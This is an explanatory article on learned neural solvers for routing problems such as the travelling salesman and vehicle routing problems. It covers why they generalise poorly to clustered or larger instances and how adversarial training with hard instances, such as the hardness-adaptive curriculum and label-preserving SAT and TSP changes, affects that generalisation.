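# Does training on hard instances make learned optimisation solvers generalise better?

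## What is a learned solver, and why does it fail on unfamiliar instances?

A learned solver is a neural network trained to output solutions to an optimisation problem, such as the order in which a van should visit a hundred addresses. Researchers usually call the field neural combinatorial optimisation. Conventional solvers start afresh on every problem, using search procedures that specialists designed by hand. A learned solver has one long training phase, then produces solutions to new problems quickly. Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, counted 344 such methods for vehicle routing alone.

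These solvers do well on problems that resemble their training data and often badly on others. One proposed remedy is to search for problems on which the solver does badly and train it on those. Whether the benefit extends to problems of a different kind is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "different" means. (The phrase "learned optimiser" also names trained replacements for gradient descent and, in alignment theory, models that run an internal search; both are separate subjects.)

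### Two routing problems and the optimality gap

Most experiments use one of two problems. The travelling salesman problem (TSP) asks for the shortest closed tour that visits every given point once. A concrete set of points, such as the coordinates of 100 cities, is an instance. In the usual version the points lie in a plane and distances are straight lines, so a tour $\pi$ through points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ has length

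$$L(\pi) = \lVert x_{\pi_n} - x_{\pi_1} \rVert + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lVert x_{\pi_i} - x_{\pi_{i+1}} \rVert .$$

The TSP is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance exactly without the running time growing very quickly as instances get larger. Good exact solvers still exist, and the best known is Concorde. *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Joshi, Cappart and colleagues, 2020) reports that the largest instance Concorde had solved contained 109,399 points and took 7.5 months.

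The capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP) adds a depot and vehicles of limited capacity to the TSP. The goal is to divide the customers, each with a demand, into routes that start and end at the depot, keep each vehicle's load within capacity, and cover the least total distance. *POMO* (Kwon, Choo and colleagues, 2020) uses a benchmark version in which 100 customers have demands between 1 and 9 and a vehicle holds 50 units, so a typical instance needs ten routes or more. How customers are grouped and how they are ordered within each group depend on each other, which makes the CVRP harder in practice than a TSP of the same size.

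The standard measure of solution quality is the optimality gap:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{cost of the solver's solution} - \text{optimal cost}}{\text{optimal cost}} \times 100\% .$$

If the best tour has length 8.0 and the solver returns one of length 8.4, the gap is 5%. Researchers prefer this ratio to the plain difference because enlarging the map tenfold raises the difference from 0.4 to 4 but leaves the gap at 5%. Computing thousands of exact optima for the CVRP would take too long, so researchers measure the gap against a strong conventional heuristic instead. This gap can be negative, because a learned solver can beat the heuristic. In the comparison by Kwon and colleagues, one slow learned method averaged 15.57 on 100-customer instances, while the reference heuristic, LKH3, averaged 15.68.

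### Building a tour and learning from its length

The solvers in most of this literature are construction solvers: they build a solution from nothing, one point at a time. An encoder network first processes all the coordinates and produces a vector for each point, which describes the point in relation to the rest. A decoder network then combines these vectors with a summary of the partial tour, chiefly its first and latest points, and computes a score for every candidate. Points already on the tour receive a score of minus infinity, a device known as masking. The remaining scores become probabilities. The solver either takes the most probable point (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the tour, and repeats the step until no point is left. The probability of a whole tour $\tau$ on instance $x$ is the product of the probabilities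 of its steps:

$$p_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t} p_\theta(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, x),$$

where $a_t$ is the point added at step $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters.

One could train such a network to imitate optimal tours, but somebody would have to compute those tours first. Reinforcement learning avoids the expense, because it needs only the length of the tour that the network produced, and that is a simple sum. The usual algorithm is REINFORCE, which estimates the gradient of the expected tour length as

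$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta} \big( (L(\tau) - b(x)) \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau \mid x) \big).$$

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes tour $\tau$ more likely. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so tours longer than the baseline $b(x)$ become less likely and shorter ones become more likely.

Suppose the network samples tours of length 7.9, 8.2 and 8.5 on one instance. With a baseline of 8.2, the weights are −0.3, 0 and +0.3, so the update makes the shortest tour more likely and the longest less likely. With no baseline, the weights are the lengths themselves, which are all positive and nearly equal. Each update would then push down the probability of every sampled tour, good or bad, and the preference for shorter tours would emerge only after averaging over many samples. Subtracting a baseline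 that depends only on the instance reduces this noise without changing the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all tours always sum to one.

Most later studies build on two solvers of this type. *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018) introduced the Attention Model, which uses the attention layers found in language models. Its baseline is the length of the tour that a stored copy of the network finds by greedy decoding. POMO (Policy Optimization with Multiple Optima) uses nearly the same network but trains it differently. A closed tour through 100 cities is the same whichever city is listed first, so POMO builds 100 tours per instance, one from each starting city, and uses their average length as a shared baseline. At test time it keeps the best of the 100, and can repeat the process on eight flipped or rotated copies of the map.

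On 100-city instances, Kwon and colleagues' change in training cut the gap of a single greedy tour from 3.51% to 1.07%. With all starting cities and the eight copies, the gap fell to 0.14%, and 10,000 instances took about a minute. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*, observe that later construction solvers often extend these two models. POMO's training scheme is still in use. *Cluster-Aware Attention-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pickup and Delivery Problems* (2026) adopts both the parallel starts and the shared baseline.

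### Why the training points are uniform

Training POMO uses 100,000 fresh instances per epoch (one round of training) for up to 2,000 epochs, or up to 200 million instances in total. No archive of real delivery problems comes near that number. Garmendia, Ceberio and Mendiburu (2022) explain in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization* that researchers use random generators because training needs very many instances and real ones are hard to obtain. The simplest generator draws each coordinate independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. It takes almost no computation, and its instances can be used immediately because reinforcement learning needs no solved examples. Using the same generator also lets researchers compare results across papers. However, Garmendia and colleagues warn that simple distributions may describe real problems poorly and that the learned rules may then fail to transfer.

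Training minimises the network's average tour length over the generator's distribution, so an instance influences the parameters only in proportion to how often the generator produces something like it. Uniform sampling almost never produces clustered maps. For any five small patches that together cover 1% of the square, the chance that 50 uniform points all land inside them is $0.01^{50}$, or one in $10^{100}$. A solver can therefore perform very badly on clustered cities without noticeably raising its training loss.

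### Layout, size and real data

In-distribution performance is how well a solver does on new instances from its training generator, and out-of-distribution generalisation is how well it does on any others. Those other instances can differ from the training instances in the layout of their points, the number of points, or both. In the CVRP, the tightness of the capacity limit can differ too. Instances from real sources usually differ in both layout and size, and may also use different rules for measuring distance.

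Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Solve Travelling Salesman Problem with Hardness-Adaptive Curriculum*, gave the first clear measurement of how a shift in layout alone affects a learned TSP solver. They held the number of cities at 50, whereas earlier tests had varied it. The solver was an Attention Model trained on uniformly distributed points. For each test instance, a generator picked between three and seven cluster centres at random in a square of side cDIST, scattered the cities around them with a standard deviation of 1, and rescaled the result to the unit square. Raising cDIST moves the clusters farther apart, so each cluster is smaller and denser after rescaling.

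| cDIST | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average optimality gap | 3.5% | 7.2% | 10.1% | 14.0% | 17.1% | 20.0% |

The same kind of solver had a gap of about 1.7% on fresh uniform instances, so the average gap at the widest spacing is roughly twelve times as large. The median gap grew about fivefold and the largest about eightyfold, which suggests that a minority of very bad tours accounts for much of the average.

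A rough calculation shows how much these maps differ from the training data. Among 50 uniform points, a city's nearest neighbour is typically about 7% of the square's side away. At cDIST 100, a cluster's standard deviation is only one or two per cent of the side, and nearest neighbours within it are often only about 1% apart. Choosing well among them requires distinctions that the network seldom had to make in training. Zhang and colleagues treat uniform sampling as cDIST zero, which is not quite right because that setting would produce a single round cloud. This inaccuracy does not affect the steady rise across the six tested values.

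Instance size is a separate problem, and training directly on large instances is a slow way to address it. Joshi and colleagues trained a solver on 12.8 million instances of 200 cities, which took 500 hours on university hardware, and it still did not beat a simple insertion rule. A model of the same design trained on instances of 20 to 50 cities did better than this solver on the 200-city test, though it also lost to the insertion rule. What a solver learns from small instances evidently transfers only partly to larger ones.

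Standard benchmark libraries combine the two shifts. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Synthetic and Real Routing Problems via LLM-Guided Instance Generation*, ran POMO, trained on uniform points, on 70 instances from the TSPLIB library. The average gap was 4.63% below 200 cities, 10.46% from 200 to 500, 26.31% from 500 to 1,000 and 64.84% from 1,000 to 5,000. POMO's gap on 100 uniform cities is 0.14%, so it does much worse even on the smallest group, where the change in size is modest. On a CVRP benchmark, the gap rose from 6.75% below 200 customers to 41.15% above 500.

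Road networks add a further complication because one-way streets and turn restrictions make the trip from A to B differ from the trip back, and a solver whose only input is coordinates cannot represent that difference. *RRNCO* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) built instances from the road maps of 100 cities and found a gap of 34.2% for POMO on the TSP with asymmetric distances. When the locations were also clustered, the gap reached 146.9%, meaning tours almost two and a half times as long as the reference. Part of the problem is the missing input, since MatNet, a solver that takes the full table of distances, had a gap of only 4.0% after training on the road data. But the same design trained on artificial asymmetric distances had a gap of 110.7% on the real roads, so the right input is of little use if the training instances don't resemble real road networks.

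Ba and colleagues conclude from their benchmarking that learned solvers probably transfer poorly because their training distribution is narrow, not because they have a fundamental defect. An experiment by Zhu and colleagues supports this explanation more strongly for changes in city layout than for changes in instance size. They trained POMO further on synthetic 100-city instances designed to resemble TSPLIB, without changing its network. The gap on instances with fewer than 200 cities fell by about three quarters, from 4.63% to 1.10%, while the gap on those with more than 1,000 cities fell by only a third, from 64.84% to 43.06%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Zhu and colleagues had selected their instance generators by performance on 48 of the 70 test instances.

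### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Zhu and colleagues knew which benchmark they wanted to resemble. Adversarial training needs no such target, because it uses the solver's own failures to decide what to train on. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) set out the formulation for image classifiers that later work follows, and traced its ancestry to robust optimisation, the study of decisions that hold up in the worst case. In outline:

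$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big( \max_{\tilde{x} \in \mathcal{N}(x)} \ell(\tilde{x}; \theta) \Big).$$

Here $x$ is a clean instance, meaning one drawn from the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and left unaltered. The set $\mathcal{N}(x)$ contains the permitted alterations of $x$, and $\ell$ measures how badly the solver does.

The inner maximisation changes the instance while the solver stays fixed. Starting from the clean cities, the procedure computes how a small movement of each city would change the loss, moves the cities in the direction that raises it, and brings any that have left the permitted set back inside. Repeating this for several steps produces an adversarial instance. The outer minimisation then updates the solver on that instance with an ordinary training step of the kind described above. The two steps alternate because an instance the solver handled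 badly before an update may be easy after it. Hardness here therefore depends on both the solver and the instance. The simplest version, vanilla adversarial training, uses one attack on one model and then trains the model on the results. Because the inner steps take a lot of extra computation, Zhou and colleagues begin from a solver that has already finished its normal training.

The choice of $\ell$ is less obvious in routing than in image recognition. Raw tour length is unsuitable because spreading the cities out lengthens every tour, including the best one. The optimality gap is the natural choice, but computing it requires an optimal solution for every altered instance. The hardness-adaptive curriculum of Zhang and colleagues avoids this requirement by using an estimate instead.

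The terms "attack" and "defence" come from computer security and can mislead. By an "attacker", Zhou and colleagues mean a method for generating instances on which the current model underperforms. They point out that in combinatorial optimisation there may be nobody trying to sabotage the solver.

Altered routing instances also differ from altered images. An attack on an image classifier changes pixels too slightly for a person to notice, because the picture must keep its correct label. Moving a city produces another valid TSP instance, whose optimal tour may be quite different, so the change need not be invisible, and a bad tour on the altered map is a real error. The size of $\mathcal{N}(x)$ is therefore a design choice that affects generalisation. The min-max objective covers the worst case within that set but gives no guarantee outside it, and a tightly clustered map or a 5,000-city benchmark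 may lie well outside any set built around 100 uniform points.

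## How can a solver's own errors be turned into training instances?

Zhang and colleagues designed the hardness-adaptive curriculum (HAC) to turn a TSP solver's errors into training instances without computing optimal tours during training. A curriculum is a rule for choosing which examples a model trains on at each stage. HAC estimates how badly the current solver does on a map, moves the cities so that the solver does worse, and gives the maps with the worst results more influence on the next update.

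According to *DCL-GPGLS* (2026), a study of curricula for large vehicle routing problems, any curriculum needs a definition of difficulty and a schedule. An earlier curriculum for learned TSP solvers measured difficulty by the number of cities, which cannot distinguish an easy 50-city map from a hard one. Research on conventional heuristics offered other measures, such as how many edges a local search switches, but Zhang and colleagues considered these unsuitable because they describe a different kind of solver. HAC measures difficulty for the solver being trained, so the measure changes as that solver learns. *DCL-GPGLS* applies the same principle to a method that evolves search rules. After every generation, it re-estimates the difficulty of each instance and adjusts how often it samples that instance, whereas HAC also alters the instances themselves.

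### Estimating the gap without an optimal tour

To avoid solving every new map exactly, Zhang and colleagues compare the solver with a slightly improved version of itself. They take the current solver, apply a few more gradient steps, and use the result, which they call the surrogate, as the reference. The hardness of map $x$ is

$$H(x) = \frac{L_\theta(x) - L_{\theta'}(x)}{L_{\theta'}(x)} .$$

Here $L_\theta(x)$ is the average length of the tours that the solver samples on the map, and $L_{\theta'}(x)$ is the same average for the surrogate. $H$ is large if a little more training would shorten the tours a great deal. Zhang and colleagues use the average length rather than the shortest because the generator needs derivatives, and a minimum is difficult to differentiate.

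The estimate can never exceed the true gap. No tour is shorter than the optimal length $L^*(x)$, so $L_{\theta'}(x) \ge L^*(x)$, and dividing the solver's length by a larger number gives a smaller ratio:

$$H(x) = \frac{L_\theta(x)}{L_{\theta'}(x)} - 1 \;\le\; \frac{L_\theta(x)}{L^*(x)} - 1 = \text{gap}(x).$$

The two sides are equal when the surrogate's tours are optimal. Suppose the solver's tours average 6.0, the surrogate's average 5.7, and the best tour has length 5.5. Then $H$ is 0.3/5.7, or about 5.3%, while the true gap is 0.5/5.5, or about 9.1%. The surrogate's own error accounts for the whole difference. If $G$ is the solver's gap and $G'$ the surrogate's, the definitions give

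$$1 + G = (1 + H)(1 + G').$$

In the example the surrogate's gap is 3.6%, and 1.053 × 1.036 is 1.091.

A large $H$ therefore proves that the solver does badly, but the gap can be any size when $H$ is small. Suppose the solver and the surrogate both average 6.0 on a map whose best tour has length 5.0. The gap is 20%, yet $H$ is zero, so HAC treats this map as easier than one where the solver averages 5.7 and the surrogate finds the optimum of 5.5, a gap of only 3.6%. The solver and the surrogate are likely to share failures like this because the few gradient steps between them leave most of the network's behaviour unchanged.

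In effect, $H$ measures how much the solver could improve soon rather than how wrong it is. This may be an advantage when choosing the next batch of training data, since a map on which a few updates achieve nothing might be a poor use of those updates. The drawback is that $H$ can miss the solver's most persistent weaknesses for as long as a few updates don't reduce them.

Li, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem*, build on HAC but replace the further-trained surrogate with a stored baseline model, which they overwrite with the current solver whenever the solver does better on a validation set. Their reference is therefore an earlier version of the solver. The lower bound still holds, since it holds for any reference that produces valid tours, but $H$ no longer estimates what further training would gain.

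### Moving the cities to make a map harder

The generator carries out the inner maximisation of adversarial training on uniformly random cities, with $H$ as the loss:

$$x' = x + \eta \, \nabla_x H(x), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = \phi(x').$$

The step size is $\eta$, and $\phi$ rescales the result to the unit square. A larger $\eta$ or more steps should give a harder map.

Zhang and colleagues derive this rule from a probability distribution over maps with density proportional to $e^{H(x)}$. The gradient of the log-density is the gradient of $H$, because the normalising constant does not depend on the map. They cite Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that follows such gradients and adds random noise at each step. HAC's update has no noise term, so it makes maps harder without sampling from that distribution, and its only source of variety is the random starting maps.

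Computing the gradient takes some care. If a city moves slightly, a given tour changes length smoothly, but the solver may also switch to a different tour, and a discrete switch has no derivative. The probabilities of the tours do vary smoothly with the coordinates. Write the average length as a sum over all tours, $L_\theta(x) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau \mid x) L(\tau, x)$, and apply the product rule, using the identity $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$:

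$$\nabla_x L_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta} \big( L(\tau, x) \, \nabla_x \log p_\theta(\tau \mid x) + \nabla_x L(\tau, x) \big).$$

A map of 50 cities has about $3 \times 10^{62}$ distinct tours, too many to evaluate the sum directly. But the right-hand side is an average over the solver's own tours, so a modest sample of them gives an unbiased estimate. REINFORCE trains the solver with the same policy-gradient method, but the derivatives here are with respect to the cities' coordinates instead of the network's parameters.

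The part containing $\log p_\theta$ moves the cities so that the solver becomes more likely to choose long tours. The part containing $\nabla_x L$ moves them so that the tours it already chooses become longer. (In the formula that Zhang and colleagues print, the solver's average length stands where the length of the individual tour belongs. Read literally, this would make the $\log p_\theta$ part average to zero, because the probabilities always sum to one.)

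To get from here to the gradient of $H$, Zhang and colleagues treat the surrogate's tour length as a constant, which gives

$$\nabla_x H(x) \approx \frac{\nabla_x L_\theta(x)}{L_{\theta'}(x)} .$$

With this simplification, the surrogate affects only how far the cities move, not in which direction. They move in the direction that lengthens the solver's average tour. A full derivative would also subtract the change in the length of the surrogate's tours, which would discourage movements that lengthen both sets of tours alike. Without that correction, simply spreading the cities out can count as an improvement.

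Rescaling removes the crudest form of this. In each dimension, $\phi$ subtracts the smallest coordinate and divides by the range, so a map that has only grown returns to its original shape. Uneven movements still distort the map. For example, if three cities have horizontal coordinates 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and the gradient step pushes the last one out to 1.4, rescaling gives 0, 0.23 and 1. The two cities that did not move are now closer together, at 0.23 apart instead of 0.3, and farther from the third. One city that moves a long way can compress all the rest. Because $\phi$ treats the two dimensions separately, it can also stretch a map more in one direction than the other, which may change the optimal tour.

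A single step moves most cities only slightly. Li and colleagues found a median shift of about 0.023 per coordinate, which leaves HAC's training maps fairly close to uniform.

Other researchers have since reused the generator in modified form. Zhou and colleagues drop the surrogate and raise the quantity

$$\ell(x;\theta) = \frac{L(\tau)}{b(x)} \log p_\theta(\tau \mid x),$$

where $b(x)$ is the baseline from REINFORCE. They rescale only when a city has left the square, and they extend the method to the CVRP by altering the customers' demands as well as their positions, rounding each new demand to a whole number between 1 and 9. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, apply the same formula to problems with several objectives at once. They generate their hard instances once, from the pretrained solver, and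 keep that pool fixed during training. HAC generates new ones in every epoch, at greater cost, so its hard maps reflect the solver's recent weaknesses.

### Mixing and weighting the instances

HAC starts with a solver that has already trained on uniform maps. Each epoch then proceeds as follows:

1. Generate a dataset that mixes fresh uniform maps with hard maps from the generator.
2. For each batch, compute $H$ for every map using the current solver.
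3. Convert these values into weights, multiply each map's REINFORCE gradient by its weight, and update the solver with the sum.
4. At the end of the epoch, raise a parameter $T$, the temperature.

The weights come from a softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(F(H(x_i))/T\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(F(H(x_j))/T\big)} .$$

$F$ is an optional transformation of the hardness $H$. If $F$ leaves $H$ unchanged, the ratio between two maps' weights is $\exp((H_1 - H_2)/T)$, where $T$ is the temperature. For two maps with $H = 0.05$ and $H = 0.01$, the ratio at $T = 0.02$ is $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. At $T = 0.2$ the ratio is $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.2, and the weights are about 0.55 and 0.45.

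Even at a low temperature, a rare hard map does not dominate a large batch. Zhang and colleagues use batches of 512. If one map has $H = 0.05$ and the other 511 have $H = 0.01$, the hard one receives about 1.4% of the total weight at $T = 0.02$, compared with 0.2% under equal weighting. The generator therefore affects the overall content of training more than the weights do, because it determines how many hard maps the batch contains. A low temperature also amplifies noise in $H$, which is estimated from a sample of tours. At $T = 0.02$, overestimating $H$ by 0.02 multiplies a map's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others.

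Because $T$ rises after every epoch, the weights become more equal and the emphasis on hard maps weakens as training goes on. The weights also even out at any fixed temperature as the solver improves, because learning to handle the hard maps shrinks the differences in $H$. Unlike classical curricula, which move from easy examples to difficult ones, HAC puts the most weight on failures at the start, when the solver has seen only uniform maps, and later weights the mixture more evenly.

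The published descriptions disagree on this schedule. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues explicitly increases $T$. Zhou and colleagues, who reimplemented HAC as a baseline and describe their settings as following the original, start $T$ at 20 and decrease it linearly. They use the hyperbolic tangent for $F$, which keeps its values between −1 and 1, so at $T = 20$ no map can have more than about 1.1 times the weight of another. Their version therefore begins with almost equal weights and moves towards the hard maps later. They also compute hardness from the formula $\ell$ given above, without a surrogate. Because their HAC results are for a variant, a difference from the original findings could come from the schedule or the hardness measure.

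### How much harder are the generated maps?

Zhang and colleagues ran all their experiments on maps of 50 cities, using an Attention Model with three encoder layers. They used Gurobi, a commercial exact solver, to find the optimal tours for evaluation. They first took a solver trained on uniform maps and tested it on 100 maps from each source, with the hardness-adaptive generator's step size set to 5.

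| Source of test maps | Solver's average length | Optimal average length | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5.80 | 5.70 | 1.70% |
| Hardness-adaptive generator | 4.86 | 4.35 | 12.36% |

The larger gap probably comes from the compression described above, in which a few cities move outwards and rescaling draws the rest together. It does not come from simply stretching the maps, because the generated maps have shorter optimal tours than the uniform ones. The solver's average excess length grows about fivefold, from 0.10 to 0.51, and the gap grows about sevenfold because the optimal tours are also shorter.

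Zhang and colleagues report a larger increase in their abstract, where they say their instances are ten times harder than those from existing methods, which their introduction defines as fixed uniform sampling. The averages they report are close to ten times but below it. They also varied the step size, and the last row of the table divides each gap by the solver's 1.70% gap on uniform maps.

| Step size η | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
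|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality gap | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 12.4% | 14.7% |
| Multiple of 1.70% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 7.3 | 8.6 |

The largest multiple is 8.6, or 9.5 using the upper end of the reported spread at that setting (16.1%). "Ten times" is therefore a generous rounding of these averages.

The gaps at the two smallest step sizes are also hard to explain. A step of nearly zero should leave the map nearly uniform, with a gap close to 1.70%, and any movement along the gradient should raise that gap. But the gap at $\eta = 0.1$ is 0.7%, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain why. They may have run the sweep with a better-trained solver or a different decoding method. If so, 1.70% is the wrong reference for these figures, and the true multiple could be above 20. The rise from 0.7% to 14.7% still supports the more modest conclusion that larger steps give harder maps, though steps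 beyond 5 add little.

Uniform sampling is also a weak baseline. In the same researchers' cluster-spread test, a simple generator that doesn't use the solver produced larger average gaps at its two widest settings than HAC's generator did at any step size. But HAC can find difficult maps without anyone having to guess beforehand that clusters would be difficult.

The hardness-adaptive generator also keeps finding hard maps as training continues. Zhang and colleagues continued to train the solver with each generator in turn and recorded the distribution of gaps at successive epochs. The gaps shrank for both generators, which confirms that hardness depends on the state of the solver. Throughout, the hardness-adaptive maps covered a wider range of gaps than the uniform ones.

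### Does training on these maps help on clustered ones?

To test generalisation, Zhang and colleagues trained solvers in four ways, using either uniform maps or maps from the hardness-adaptive generator, with either equal weights or the softmax weights. Each epoch used 10,000 maps, and the generator had a step size of 5. They evaluated the solvers on 10,000 clustered maps, a type that none of the four schemes deliberately included, and averaged the results over 15 repetitions.

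The generator produced the main improvement. Solvers trained on its maps had clearly smaller gaps on clustered maps than solvers trained on uniform ones. Zhang and colleagues report that the weights reduced the variation in the results and made training faster. They show the comparison only as curves over 30 epochs, without a table of final values, so the size of each contribution is uncertain, and the evidence is weaker for the weights than for the generator. The vertical axis runs from 7% to 12%, so even the best scheme left a gap several times the 1.70% that a solver of this kind has on uniform maps.

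"Faster" here means fewer epochs. An epoch of HAC takes more computation than an epoch of uniform sampling, because the solver must build tours and pass gradients back to the coordinates to make each hard map, and the surrogate needs computation too. HAC's advantage would therefore be smaller at equal computing time, but the published curves are not enough to work out by how much. The four-way design also lacks a group trained on maps with cities moved at random by similar distances, which would have separated the benefit of targeting the solver's errors from the benefit of simply departing from uniform maps. Zhang and colleagues did not retest the HAC-trained solvers on uniform maps either, so their experiments do not show whether the training that improved results on clusters worsened them on ordinary instances.

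Li and colleagues later reran HAC and published final values. They took a solver trained on uniform maps and trained it further, either on more uniform maps or with HAC, so extra training alone cannot explain the difference between the two results. Averaged over five runs, the HAC solver had a gap of 9.10% on clustered maps, within the range of the original curves. They also built a more realistic test, TSPLib50, with 10,000 maps of 50 points each, drawn at random from TSPLIB instances. Its layouts come from real sources, but its maps are the same size as the training maps, so size cannot explain a failure on it.

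On TSPLib50, HAC mainly improved the worst tours. Among the 0.5% of maps with the highest gaps (about 50 maps), the average gap fell from 33.2% to 13.4%, which is still large. The average gap over all maps fell less, from 2.50% to 1.82%, because most of them are easy even for the uniform-trained solver and leave little room for improvement.

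## How can an altered instance be trusted when its optimal solution is unknown?

HAC has to estimate a solver's gap because moving the cities, even slightly, can change the best tour, and finding the new one requires solving the map again. For example, if four cities sit at the corners of a square and a fifth at its exact centre, the best tour goes round the square and visits the fifth between two neighbouring corners. All four sides are equally good for this. Moving the fifth city slightly down makes the bottom side the only best choice, and moving it slightly up does the same for the top side. On larger maps the change can spread to more of the tour, and Zhou and colleagues warn that modifying a small part of a routing instance can change its optimal solution significantly.

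Archetti, Bertazzi and Speranza (2003), in *Reoptimizing the traveling salesman problem*, proved that finding the best tour after adding or removing one city is NP-hard even when the best tour of the original map is known. *Reusing Optimal TSP Solutions for Locally Modified Input Instances* has a similar result for changing the cost of a single edge, the direct link between two cities. If the costs can be arbitrary, knowing the original best tour gives no advantage in the worst case.

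The harm an unknown optimum does depends on how the solver learns. Reinforcement learning uses only the length of the solver's own tour, so an unknown optimum cannot introduce a false answer into training. A supervised solver learns to reproduce a label, which is the answer supplied with each instance. If the instance changes but the label does not, training may teach the solver a mistake.

Two research groups restricted how an instance could be altered. One allowed only changes for which the new answer follows directly from the old one, and the other only changes that cannot make the optimum worse.

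### Changes that come with a correct answer

Geisler, Sommer and colleagues took the first approach in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2021). They call a set of permitted changes sound if every altered instance has a correct label, and efficient if computing that label does not require a solver. They developed sound and efficient changes for the TSP and for Boolean satisfiability (SAT).

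A SAT instance is a formula whose variables can each be true or false, and the task is to decide whether any assignment of values makes the whole formula true. The formula is a list of clauses joined by "and" ($\land$). Each clause is a list of literals joined by "or" ($\lor$), where a literal is a variable or its negation ($\lnot$). Every clause therefore needs at least one true literal. Geisler and colleagues permit three kinds of change:

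| Name | Starting formula | Permitted change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Satisfiable, with a known solution | Add or remove literals, as long as every clause keeps one that the known solution makes true | $(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_3)$ becomes $(x_1) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_3)$ |
| DEL | Unsatisfiable | Remove literals, leaving at least one in every clause | $(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1) \land (\lnot x_2)$ becomes $(x_1) \land (\lnot x_1) \land (\lnot x_2)$ |
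| ADC | Unsatisfiable | Add clauses | $(x_1) \land (\lnot x_1)$ becomes $(x_1) \land (\lnot x_1) \land (x_2 \lor x_3)$ |

In the first example, the known solution sets all three variables to true. It still works after the change because $x_1$ satisfies the first clause and $x_3$ the second. An unsatisfiable formula stays unsatisfiable after either of its changes, because removing a literal leaves fewer ways to satisfy a clause and adding a clause imposes one more condition.

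Adding a clause to a satisfiable formula can make it unsatisfiable. The formula $(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (\lnot x_1)$ has a solution, with $x_1$ false and $x_2$ true, but adding the clause $(\lnot x_2)$ removes it. Solutions to nearby formulas can also be of little help in solving the new one. In *Finding Optimal Solutions With Neighborly Help*, Burjons, Frei and colleagues (2019) showed that finding a satisfying assignment for a formula is still NP-hard when a satisfying assignment is supplied for every formula that results from deleting a single clause.

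For the TSP, Geisler and colleagues insert a new city $Z$ into a map whose best tour they already know. Visiting $Z$ between cities $A$ and $B$ adds a detour of

$$\delta(A,B) = d(A,Z) + d(Z,B) - d(A,B),$$

where $d$ is distance. They compare this detour for every pair of cities, including pairs that are not neighbours on the tour. If the pair with the smallest detour, say $P$ and $Q$, are neighbours on the best tour, then inserting $Z$ between them gives the best tour of the enlarged map.

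Removing $Z$ from any tour of the enlarged map and joining its two neighbours $A$ and $B$ directly gives a tour of the original map, whose length is at least the original optimum $L^*$. The tour with $Z$ therefore had length at least $L^* + \delta(A,B)$, which is at least $L^* + \delta(P,Q)$. Inserting $Z$ between $P$ and $Q$ achieves exactly this length, so the resulting tour is optimal.

For example, suppose the four original cities are the corners of a unit square, so the best tour has length 4, and $Z$ is 0.1 above the midpoint of the bottom side. The detour through $Z$ between the two bottom corners is about 0.02, and the next smallest, between diagonally opposite corners, is about 0.13. The bottom corners are neighbours on the best tour, so the new optimum is about 4.02.

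If $Z$ is at the centre, the detour between opposite corners is zero, but those corners are not neighbours on the tour. The condition therefore fails, even though inserting $Z$ into any side gives the best tour, with length 4.41. This shows that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that it rules out some correct insertions. Ignoring it would still be risky, because Archetti and colleagues showed that inserting a new city at the cheapest place on the old tour can, in the worst case, give a tour 1.5 times as long as the best one.

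With 100 cities there are only 4,950 pairs to compare, so the check is fast. After one successful insertion the new best tour is known, and the procedure can insert another city. However, the method can only produce new solved instances from a map that somebody has already solved.

The restrictions also limit what the altered instances can test. The three SAT rules never change whether a formula is satisfiable, so an attack built on them cannot show whether a solver responds correctly to a small change that flips the answer. The TSP rule similarly excludes any new city that would force the rest of the tour into a different order. Both problems are difficult because small changes like these can alter the solution.

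### Why exact answers remove the trade-off in principle

Image classifiers tend to lose accuracy on ordinary pictures when they become more robust to altered ones. Geisler and colleagues argue that a sufficiently expressive combinatorial solver need not face this trade-off if the labels of the altered instances are exact.

In outline, let $y^*(x)$ be the correct answer to instance $x$ and $f(x)$ the solver's answer. Define the clean error and the adversarial error as

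$$R(f) = \Pr\big(f(x) \ne y^*(x)\big), \qquad R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \Pr\big(f(\tilde{x}) \ne y^*(\tilde{x}) \text{ for some } \tilde{x} \in \mathcal{N}(x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{N}(x)$ contains the permitted alterations of $x$. A solver that always gives the correct answer has $f = y^*$, so both errors are zero. If the network can represent this function, one setting of its parameters minimises both errors at once, along with any weighted sum of them.

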